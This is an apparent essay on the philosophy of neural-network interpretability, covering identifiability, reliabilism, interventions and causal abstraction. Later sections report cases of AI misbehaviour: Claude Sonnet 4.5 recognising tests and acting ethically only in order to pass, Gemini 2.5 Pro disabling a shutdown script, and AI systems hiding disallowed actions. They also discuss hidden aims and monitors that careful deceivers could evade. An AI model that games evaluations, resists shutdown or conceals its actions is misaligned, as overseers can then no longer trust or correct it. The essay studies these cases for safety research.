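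In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop retreats to a weaker claim, that every open system implements the trace of a program's run over a finite time. People who study networks can go beyond a trace by running other inputs and changing activations to see whether the proposed computation still holds. A mapping like Putnam's would soon fail these tests. A more flexible mapping might pass, and a theorem shows that under certain assumptions such a mapping can align any algorithm with any network.

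Shagrir points out that one system may implement several machines at once, even on Chalmers's account. A simple example is a device with two inputs whose output voltage is high if at least one input is high. The device computes "or" if we read high voltage as "true" and low voltage as "false". If we swap these labels, it computes "and", because the output is then true only when both inputs are true. Both readings are correct for all four combinations of inputs, including any that never occur.

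### From Karl to a chess program

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, asks Lewis's question about AI systems. What does a network believe, and what are its goals, given its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus the relevant facts about its surroundings? Chalmers considers the task more realistic for AI because researchers can know almost everything about the algorithm, whereas nobody could know as much about a person as Lewis supposed we know about Karl. He proposes that researchers build a "thought logging" system to list a network's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

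A list of active concepts would not be enough to determine what a network is representing. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A system might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Chalmers does not assume that networks have minds. He is willing to use "goal" in a thin sense, in which a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

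To produce such a log, researchers would need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Most theories start from the information a state carries or from its influence on behaviour, but Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither is sufficient by itself. Information works well for explaining how a state represents the edges in an image, but less well for explaining how one represents addition or democracy. A state's effects are often compatible with several different contents. More and more theories combine the two approaches, but nobody has a complete theory.

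Some of the relevant facts may also lie outside the network. Putnam argued in 1975 that the meaning of "water" depends on which liquid is around the speaker. On a planet where another substance looked and behaved the same, our exact counterparts would use the word to mean that substance. By the same reasoning, two networks with identical weights and activations could represent different liquids. Chalmers suggests that interpreters use facts about the surroundings when they have them, and otherwise settle for a description that fits both cases, such as "the clear liquid around here".

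Chalmers thinks that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict its actions better, but that an account of its goals can explain why it acted. Both readings can be correct, just as descriptions of the 6502 at different levels can all be correct. It is harder to accept two readings that answer the same question and contradict each other.

### When is a reading unique?

Méloux and colleagues make the problem more precise. Before asking whether the evidence singles out one explanation, researchers have to choose which questions it should answer, which explanations they will allow, and how they will measure error. A question might be what the network outputs for ordinary inputs, or what it would output if someone set a certain activation to zero. The error of an explanation e is then

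L(e) = the average, over all the questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the chosen measure and the average gives more weight to the questions that matter more. The task is identifiable if only one of the allowed explanations has the smallest possible error, up to differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of all the axes.

Both divisions of the activation (3,1) have zero error if the only question is what the vector is, the allowed explanations are sums of two directions, and the error is the distance from (3,1). The task is then not identifiable. A researcher could also ask what the later layers do after an edit, or could allow only certain directions. Either change might break the tie, but the researcher has to choose it, because the recording does not specify which questions to ask.

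Méloux and colleagues conclude that no explanation is correct independently of the purpose it serves. But they also hold that once someone has made the three choices, it is an objective matter which of the allowed explanations has the smallest error. People can still make those choices to favour the explanation they like, so Méloux and colleagues ask them to report what they chose.

### One output, two paths

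In a tiny network that Méloux and colleagues use as an example, the input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is the larger of the two copies:

Y = max(A, B)

The output therefore always equals the input. Suppose that a researcher wants to find the circuit, meaning the set of nodes that produces this output, and tests each proposed circuit by setting all the other nodes to 0. The output still equals the input with only A left, with only B left, and with both. Only the empty circuit fails, because it gives 0 when X is 1. Three explanations fit perfectly, and preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two, A alone and B alone. Testing further ordinary inputs cannot decide between them, because there are only two and the researcher has already tried both.

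It helps to ask what happens when someone sets one node to 1 while the input is 0, because a circuit that leaves that node out predicts that the change will make no difference.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both nodes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

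Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in every column. The preference for small circuits had excluded the right answer.

Other interventions would have been misleading. If X is 1 and someone sets only A to 0, the output stays at 1 because B still carries the signal. Setting only B to 0 doesn't change the output either. Someone who damaged one node at a time, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors, would conclude that neither node matters.

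Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination, because each of the two paths is sufficient for the output. They distinguish it from underspecification, in which many explanations fit because researchers allow too many, a common problem with probes and autoencoders. Allowing fewer explanations helps with underspecification, but researchers need to ask more questions to address overdetermination. If at least one allowed explanation is perfect, extra questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. In the tiny network, the questions to add are obvious. In a large network, a second path may work only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal it.

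### Too little evidence, or nothing to find?

When two readings fit the evidence equally well, the mildest conclusion is that more evidence is needed. This was the right conclusion about the two paths before anyone had intervened, since it took only one more experiment to choose between them.

A stronger conclusion is that one of the readings is true but no possible evidence would show which. Quine thought that rival scientific theories could fit every possible observation equally well, but he did not infer that there are no facts about the world.

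Quine did draw the most radical conclusion about translation, that there is no fact about which of two rival translations is right. Noam Chomsky objected that translation is no different from physics. Rival theories do not show that there are no facts about tables and trees, he argued, so rival translations do not show that there are no facts about meaning. Quine answered that even if we accept one theory of nature and take all the physical facts to be as it describes them, both translations of "gavagai" still fit. He believed that the physical facts must fix all the others, so he thought that nothing was left to make one translation right.

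Lewis agreed that two physically identical Karls could not have different beliefs. He was more optimistic because he thought the right principles, applied to all the physical facts, would usually leave little room for disagreement. The corresponding assumption is hard to deny for a network, because nothing beyond its weights, inputs and surroundings seems able to make a reading true. If two readings really tied on everything, including every possible intervention, there would be no hidden fact to favour one of them.

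No researcher, however, can try every input or every combination of changes to a large network, and two explanations might differ only in a case that nobody will ever test. There would then be a fact about which explanation is correct, but nobody could find it out. Most reported ties support only the mildest conclusion. Méloux and colleagues' argument that common interpretability tasks are not identifiable is a criticism of the tasks as researchers now set them, and it does not show that networks lack definite mechanisms.

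The device that computes "or" or "and" is a better candidate for a case where no fact settles which reading is correct, at least considered on its own. Both readings imply the same voltages, so no measurement or intervention on the device can favor one over the other. If someone connects its inputs to two smoke detectors and its output to an alarm, "or" becomes the natural reading, because a high voltage now goes with smoke. Without such connections, it is unclear what would make either reading wrong.

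### The realist's answer and the limits of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that a network has one ur-explanation, so at most one of two conflicting readings can match it. Realists can also borrow from Lewis's reply to Putnam. Putnam had argued that even an ideal theory leaves open what its words refer to. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "green" could mean "green until a certain date and blue afterwards", and if that date is still to come, nobody's past use of the word rules this out. Lewis answered that green things have something in common that the oddly defined things do not. In his view, when several interpretations fit, the correct one uses the most natural properties.

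A realist about networks could similarly argue that some directions are natural, perhaps those to which later layers respond. But Lewis treated it as a basic fact that certain properties are natural, which does not give researchers a way to test whether a direction is. Méloux and colleagues point out that a realist who hopes to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so the question of identifiability remains even though they do not reject realism.

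Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* proposes choosing among explanations that fit by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One virtue is simplicity, for which the paper distinguishes three measures: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. An explanation with one feature and a page of exceptions posits less than one with three plain features, but takes longer to state. A million digits of pi are long to write out but can be generated by a short program, so they are complex by the second measure and simple by the third.

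A good explanation also accounts for several observations together. Suppose that X is 1 half of the time. If A and B both copy X, the probability that both are 1 is ½. If A and B are unrelated and each is 1 half of the time, that probability is ½ × ½ = ¼. The two explanations predict A alone and B alone equally well, but only the first explains why A and B agree.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that are hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They give each explanation E the score

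log(probability of the data if E is true) − complexity of E

and call it hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. This counts against an explanation that people can patch whenever a prediction fails.

These virtues can eliminate many rivals, but they give no reason to prefer "A does the work" to "B does the work". Swapping A and B leaves the tiny network unchanged, so any measure that ignores the names of the nodes must give both explanations the same score. Checking whether an explanation is hard to vary does at least reveal a problem, since anyone can replace A with B without making the explanation worse. Simplicity is misleading here, because it ranks both explanations above the correct one. The correct one does better on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness, which is success with observations made only after the explanation was proposed. Méloux and colleagues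 also cite work in which many incompatible circuits remained after selection for both accuracy and small size.

If a tie remains, they want researchers to report all the tied explanations instead of picking one. In his postscript, Lewis suggested that in such a case we could credit Karl only with the beliefs on which the tied interpretations agree or, more daringly, with all the beliefs that any of them gives him. If we apply the cautious policy to the two paths before any intervention, we conclude that one path is enough to produce the output. Under the daring policy, we conclude that A and B both carry the signal, which happens to be true. But for the activation (3,1), the daring policy leads to a contradiction, because it makes the strength of French both 3 and 2.

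Some users don't need to choose between the readings. Someone who only wants to predict the tiny network's output can read A and ignore B, and will always be right as long as nobody interferes with the network. That isn't enough for someone who wants to stop the output, because it continues when A is switched off.

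## The view that a reliable reading needs no understanding

People often rely on instruments they don't fully understand, as they did with microscopes for about two centuries. Robert Hooke published his drawings of a flea and of the cells in cork in 1665, but the physicist Ernst Abbe didn't explain how diffraction helps form the image until 1873. Ian Hacking, who drew attention to this gap, held that people need theory to build a good microscope but not to use one, and that biologists learn to trust what they see by working on it, for example by watching a needle enter a cell.

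*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) gives similar examples. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before chemists had the concept of pH.

If a theory of the apparatus is optional, perhaps a theory of the network is too. On this view, a researcher can trust readings that keep turning out to be correct without knowing whether a direction stands for French or for legal prose, or whether there is only one correct way to divide an activation.

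### Trusting a process for its results

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that people are entitled to a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They don't have to know how the process works, just as they can trust their eyes without knowing any neuroscience. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations, calling it computational reliabilism. A large simulation takes far more steps than anyone could follow, so nobody can justify its output by checking every step. Durán and Formanek argued that people may believe the output if the simulation is reliable, and described four kinds of evidence that it is.

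Programmers can verify that a simulation's code solves its equations correctly, and validate the output by comparing it with measurements. They can check whether different models of the same thing agree, and review the successes and failures of similar simulations. They can also draw on experts, who know from practice which methods suit which problems.

All four also apply to a probe trained to detect fraud from a language model's activations. Its makers can test it on labelled conversations kept out of training, compare it with other probes, and count its mistakes over months of use. An experienced researcher will also know that a probe trained on text from one source often does worse on text from another.

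*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar case for methods that explain a network after it has been trained. People accept the judgment of human experts, even though studies have found that what experts attend to often differs from the reasoning they report. Oh concludes that it would be inconsistent to demand a complete account of a network's workings before accepting any explanation of it. In Oh's view, an explanation must be tested, but it only has to be true within stated limits. Oh excludes methods that do no better than assigning importance to inputs at random.

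Oh's defence covers only models that scientists train to predict something in nature. It leaves out generative models, which include language models. If a medical model's explanation points to a biological mechanism, researchers can look for that mechanism in the laboratory. A claim about what a language model is computing has no such outside check, because it is about the network itself.

### Neither a thermometer nor an expert

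Duede accepts that scientists can be entitled to rely on deep learning, the kind of AI that uses neural networks with many layers. But Duede thinks the familiar reasons for relying on things, starting with their track record, don't explain why.

The record of deep learning in general is no help, since nobody knows how many failed networks researchers have thrown away. The record of one network is more relevant, but it normally comes from test data of the same kind as the training data. Two networks can score equally well on such a test and behave very differently in use, and nobody can tell from the score which is better. Many real quantities also have "fat tails", meaning that extreme cases occur much more often than under a bell curve. A test set can include many unusual cases and still miss most kinds of them.

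People don't trust instruments on their track record alone. Duede divides instruments into those that work by a physical process and those that work by a procedure people designed. A Geiger counter is in the first group. A particle knocks an electron loose from a gas, and an electric field speeds up the electron, which knocks loose others until there is a measurable pulse. Once people have found the conditions under which this happens, they can rely on it. A simulation is in the second group, and people trust it because they know which mathematical principles it applies and when those principles hold.

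A trained network belongs to neither group. It runs on a physical computer, but no law of physics connects its answer to what the answer is about. It also follows a procedure, but nobody knows which principles, if any, the procedure applies.

Duede argues that a network is not like an expert either. On Duede's account, experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they say, and trusting them involves a belief about their motives, which makes no sense for a network. Oh disagrees about what makes experts trustworthy, emphasising that their judgments usually turn out right, whatever they say about how they reached them. Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification, and that methods for interpreting networks may be part of it.

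Careful testing can be enough for a thermometer but not for a network, even though a network is arguably at least as constant as mercury. The network's weights are fixed, so the same input gives the same output apart from rounding. Testing is probably enough for a thermometer because its conditions vary in only a few ways, such as pressure and the type of glass, and an experimenter like Regnault can work through them, whereas the inputs to a language model vary in more ways than anyone could list.

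Duede wrote about networks that scientists use to study the world, but the argument also applies to many methods for reading networks. Probes and sparse autoencoders are themselves trained. Their designers know exactly how they compute a result, but have no theory of when the result will be correct.

### Two laboratories change direction

For several years, leading interpretability teams hoped to take networks apart completely and explain how the parts work together. Two of the best-known teams have now made this a smaller part of their work.

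The interpretability team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced its change on 1 December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that researchers should measure their progress on "proxy tasks", which are concrete tests on present-day models that stand in for problems people expect to have with future ones. For example, researchers might have to find a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model.

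Part of the reason is that models now do things worth explaining, such as behaving differently when they recognise a test. Another part is disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team spent much of 2024 studying. It judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active entries. The scores improved, but the team didn't know what to conclude from an error that was smaller but still not zero. It learned more from testing autoencoders on tasks. The team had predicted that a probe built on an autoencoder's entries would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, and this mostly proved false. However, autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it knows facts about.

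Their main example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In Anthropic's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers don't intend, had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction associated with being tested by comparing the model's activations on one pair of contrasting prompts. When the team subtracted that direction from the model's activations, a technique called steering, the rate rose to about 8%. The team's understanding of the model's internal workings was very incomplete. More elaborate methods using sparse autoencoders did no better.

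In another case, the DeepMind team hardly needed the activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

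Nanda and colleagues still consider complete reverse engineering one of several approaches worth trying, but they want to judge it by what it achieves on tasks. They also let researchers follow their curiosity, usually for about two weeks, before they have to look for a task that would confirm the finding. Some of their proxy tasks test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model refuses harmful requests should be able to predict which change to its activations will stop it refusing.

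A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described its own change in priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to concentrate on dividing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that supervising a model by reading what it writes may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. The other main reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed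 to take. People want to know why the systems did this, and the answer often depends on what the model was computing at the time.

The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of description. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of the update, Anthropic does not consider its internal monitors reliable enough to be the main defence, but finds that they can catch problems other methods miss.

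A small project shows how researchers can judge a method by its results. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers by averaging how small changes there affect what comes later. Some positions in the text contribute mostly noise to this average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) sorted activations into groups, fitted a separate lens to each, and combined the lenses with learned weights, which in practice mostly filter out the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the new version brought out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Ayonrinde is also one of the two philosophers who argue that every network has a unique ur-explanation, so a researcher can evidently hold that view and still choose a lens by its test results.

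Neither laboratory has shown that complete understanding is impossible. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, even argues that networks are much more legible than most of the field believes. But both teams now rely on methods they can only partly explain, so the quality of their evidence for those methods matters more.

### New cases and useful artifacts

Suppose that a probe has judged 1,000 conversations and made no mistakes. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

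(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

and its makers can be fairly confident that it is wrong in fewer than three cases in 1,000. The calculation assumes that future conversations will resemble the ones already checked. If people start using the model for something else, or the company retrains it, the same 1,000 successes may mean very little.

Safety questions are often about such changes. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that an early reason for studying the inside of language models was that they behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. Nanda and colleagues recognise the problem and imagine a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly admits to itself that it should lie. The detector could score very well on a test full of such admissions and miss every model that deceives people more carefully. They advise researchers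 to keep asking how a task might differ from the problem it stands for, but researchers can only check differences that someone has thought of.

A method can also be useful even when the claim people base on it is false. The probes on a random BERT would be good enough for sorting film reviews, but only the null control showed that the network need not have learned anything about sentiment for them to work.

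The steering of Sonnet 4.5 raises a similar question. Perhaps the model would never have misbehaved outside a test, and the subtraction caused the misbehaviour because the direction also represented concepts related to acting badly. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but don't think it is what happened. To check, someone could subtract unrelated directions of the same length, or apply the same subtraction to a model that is known to behave well. The rise from 0% to 8% shows that steering changed the model's behaviour. But to treat 8% as a measurement of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, people need to understand the direction well enough to know that subtracting it removed the suspicion and did little else.

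### The errors of understanding

Those who trust a reading because of its track record can reply that relying on understanding is no safer. A track record provides an error rate, whereas nobody knows how often a convincing explanation of a network is wrong. De Luc supported his choice of mercury with a doubtful theory of heat. Nanda and colleagues once expected work on a model's internals to be more rigorous than work on its outputs, but they now think both kinds of evidence can mislead.

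This is a good reply to people who would reject a well-tested probe in favour of an untested explanation. It is less convincing as a reason to do without explanations, because even a rough explanation can indicate where a track record stops being relevant. A mercury thermometer might have given perfect readings in heated rooms for 50 years. Those readings don't reveal that it will be useless at −45 °C, but anyone who knows that mercury freezes at about −39 °C can work that out without a test or a theory of what temperature is.

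*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that in a field that rewards results, the work that survives will be whatever beats simpler methods on a task, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Its example is a method in which a second model puts activations into words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words, and the second model may add content that was never in the first.

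In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories and would have done worse if they had tried. Another replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, but expects researchers to do plenty of it anyway because they enjoy it. These arguments don't settle how a field should divide its time, and for a particular reading it is more useful to ask what someone intends to do with it.

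### A flag for review and a claim of no hidden aim

A company's model might handle a million conversations a day, 100 of which involve fraud. If a probe catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the conversations without fraud, human reviewers will receive about 1,090 conversations a day, of which roughly one in 12 involves fraud.

The company can run this system without knowing how the probe works. Reviewers look at every flagged conversation before anyone acts on it, so a false alarm takes a few minutes of their time. Each verdict also adds to the record. If customers begin to write differently and false alarms double, the reviewers will notice within days.

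The record is worse at showing what the probe misses. Each day, ten fraudulent conversations are among the almost 999,000 it does not flag, and a random check of 10,000 of those would find one only about one day in ten. The company would do better to test the probe on known examples of fraud to see how many it misses, and to follow up complaints from victims. But if the company was catching no fraud before, a probe that catches 90 out of 100 fraudulent conversations is an improvement, and even one that catches 60 may be worth having. A good record can be enough here because the company claims only that the probe helps.

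Now suppose the company wants to say that its model has no hidden aim, a goal that the model pursues but conceals from the people who train and test it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, an examination of the actual training, and tests of the finished models.

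Each of these four arguments is meant to show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, as long as they wouldn't all fail together. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the tests of the finished models and the good experience with earlier ones would both be weaker evidence.

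A reading method with a good record might seem to be what is missing. Suppose that people initially give the model a 10% chance of having a hidden aim, and that a method which never raises a false alarm finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how many hidden aims the method would find. If it finds 90% of them, the chance that the model has one falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

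but if it finds only 20%, the chance is still

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%

Researchers can measure how often they find aims they planted themselves, but they don't know whether an aim that arose by accident would be as easy to find. In one such exercise, according to Nanda and colleagues, the investigators had training documents, a small share of which were obviously suspicious, so some of them succeeded essentially through clever search. Nobody would supply such documents to investigators looking for a real hidden aim.

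Victims eventually tell a company about some of the fraud it missed. But a model that successfully conceals an aim produces the same clean results as a model that has none, so a longer clean record may do little to distinguish them. Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on its tests, but the reason it did so made the score nearly worthless as evidence. The claim that a model has no hidden aim also covers situations that haven't come up yet, including any in which the model would finally have a reason to act on one.

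Understanding the mechanism could in principle cover such situations, but Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, doesn't expect researchers to understand models well enough for that. In *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says models are too messy for interpretability to provide the "robust guarantees" that some people want from it.

If he is right, neither a record nor an explanation will establish that a large model has no hidden aim, so companies will have to rely partly on safeguards that work even if it has one. Unlike the fraud probe's results, this claim has no reviewer to check it. Anthropic judges that its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if its models did have severe misalignment of this kind.

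## Do exact interventions single out one explanation?

Someone who wants more than a good record can change a network on purpose and see what happens. Ian Hacking thought that being able to manipulate things nobody can see was the best reason to believe in them. His example, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), was an experiment in which physicists looked for fractions of an electron's charge on a small ball of niobium. They adjusted the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or positrons, the electron's positive counterparts. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

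Hacking's argument was about whether things exist, not whether theories about them are true. Physicists had changed their minds about what electrons are and might do so again, but they routinely used electrons to investigate other things. Hacking thought that nobody who does this can seriously doubt that electrons exist.

Networks look ideal for this kind of argument. Millière and Buckner use a definition from the philosophy of science on which X directly causes Y if some possible change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Biologists can rarely keep everything else fixed, but a researcher studying a network can set any activation to any value, leave the others alone, and start again from exactly the same state.

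However, the dispute about activations is over how to describe them, not whether they exist. For example, (3,1) could consist of French and a formal tone or of French and legal prose. Hacking did not claim that manipulating a thing shows which theory of it is true, so to settle this dispute, interventions on networks have to show more than he claimed interventions in physics could.

### Changing one part of an addition

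*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91. The model may add the way children learn to at school: add the ones digits (7 + 4 = 11), write 1 and carry 1, then add the tens digits and the carry (2 + 6 + 1 = 9). For 18 + 11, the ones digits make 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29. If the model adds this way, something inside it should record the carry.

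The simplest test is ablation, which means removing a part and observing what changes. Removing the carry should turn 91 into 81 and leave 29 unchanged. Jonas and Kording's transistor lesions were a crude form of this test. But "removing" an activation is ambiguous, because the later layers need some number in its place. Researchers substitute zero, the average over many inputs, or the value from another input.

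Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. Let a be the activation on the original input, a′ its value on a partner input that differs in the property of interest, and m the midpoint between the two. Replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and a dose of −1 replaces the activation with the partner's value. For example, if an activation is 4 for sums with a carry and 2 for sums without one, a dose of −1 changes 4 to 2 and 2 to 4.

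| Replacement value | Dose for a sum with a carry | Dose for a sum without a carry |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | 3 |
| The average, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, from a sum without a carry | −1 | 1 |
| 4, from a sum with a carry | 1 | −1 |

For every sum, setting this activation to zero pushes it far beyond the value that normally means "no carry", to a state that ordinary sums never produce. This does not remove the carry. Two researchers who both report ablating the same part may therefore have run quite different experiments.

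Activation patching uses only values that real inputs produce. The researcher runs the model on 18 + 11 and saves its activations, then runs it on 27 + 64 and notes the answer. The researcher then runs 27 + 64 again, but replaces the activation at one chosen place with the saved one and lets the later layers continue. If the answer changes, the activation at that place can affect the model's answer. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model patched with an activation from a prompt about France may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Paris".

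An interchange intervention is the same operation combined with a prediction, which the researcher gets by making the same swap in the proposed algorithm. With the carry from 18 + 11, the school method gives 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 for the tens and still gives 1 for the ones, so the patched model should output 81. A patch that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce that wrong answer, and even less likely to produce the predicted answers for hundreds of other pairs as well.

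### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for such predictions to match in general. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state it with two translations. One of them, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

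τ(the network's state after i) = the algorithm's state after ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a translation. Putnam's rock had to match only a single run of a program, so this is a much stricter requirement.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement does not show where in the network the carry is. Locating it requires a separate block of the network's variables for each variable in the algorithm, which is called constructive abstraction. Single neurons seldom provide such blocks because networks spread information over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, which is a reversible function (usually a rotation) that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back.

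A method called distributed alignment search trains the map until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The researcher then tests the map on new pairs of inputs. Its score, called interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. The score needs a baseline because the algorithm predicts no change when both sums have the same carry. If half of the pairs are like this, a swap that does nothing scores 50%.

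### A map for any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test can be empty. If the alignment map may be as complex as one likes, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- Someone could in principle list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
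- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem concerns swaps whose values come from actual inputs. Its conditions are fairly mild. For example, the second almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, if we ignore rounding.

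Roughly, the theorem is true because a complex enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each addition problem produces a different activation, so the map can identify "27 + 64" from its activation and assign it coordinates that include the carry, even if the network never computed one. After the swap, the reverse map only has to produce an activation from which the later layers output 81, and the third condition guarantees that one exists. The map then resembles a table of answers, so we can't learn how the network adds from a perfect score.

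Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps on two tasks. In the simpler one, a small network receives two pairs of items and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. The score for this algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, as if the separate comparisons were no longer there. It was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, and still exceeded 80% when these maps were trained on a network with random weights. An algorithm that copies the first item scored about 50% with every type of map, probably because even the non-linear maps were too small for it.

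The other task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. A model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because the untrained models do not solve the task. The largest model began to solve it after about 3,000 steps of training, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% from the start.

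The maps did fail one test, scoring low when the names had not appeared in their training. They had apparently learned to handle particular names rather than the order of the people.

Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations assume that networks store information linearly. If they drop that assumption, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

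### Which maps should count?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and are inclined to count every map as showing that the network implements the algorithm, because even a contrived map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm is a good explanation.

Their example is a pair of circuits for the task with four items. The pairwise circuit compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the results. The shortcut circuit compares the first pair but calculates the final answer directly from all four items, without comparing the second pair separately. A map can still recover the second comparison, because the second pair matches if and only if the shortcut circuit's first result equals its final answer. The shortcut circuit therefore implements the pairwise algorithm under the minimal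 definition. But to imitate a change to one comparison, a researcher may have to replace the rule for calculating another value, which is far less direct than setting a number.

Most people would hesitate to explain the shortcut circuit by a comparison it never makes. Geiger and colleagues trace this reluctance to the fact that people usually want explanations to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. For example, if a child compares each pair of shapes or faces separately, the same method should work for arrows once the child can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues want researchers to test whether an alignment supports such predictions. This is close to Hacking's standard, as his physicists believed in electrons because they could put them to new uses.

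Geiger and colleagues also consider what representation adds. A part that represents something must be able to get it wrong. Suppose a model adds correctly except that it misses the carry in 38 + 47 and answers 75. An algorithm with a special exception for this sum would fit the model perfectly, but under that algorithm 75 is not an error. People can say that the model misrepresented the carry only if they prefer the school method, which is simpler but fits slightly worse. The most accurate algorithm is therefore not always the best explanation.

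This is a good answer to the contrived maps, which failed on new names. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that such maps are very hard to find, but for the small network that was true of only one of the three algorithms. A map can also pass their test on some new inputs and fail it on others. The maps for the language models worked on new sentences with familiar names, so a researcher who never tried unfamiliar names would have believed that the maps generalised.

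### A swap that works by the wrong path

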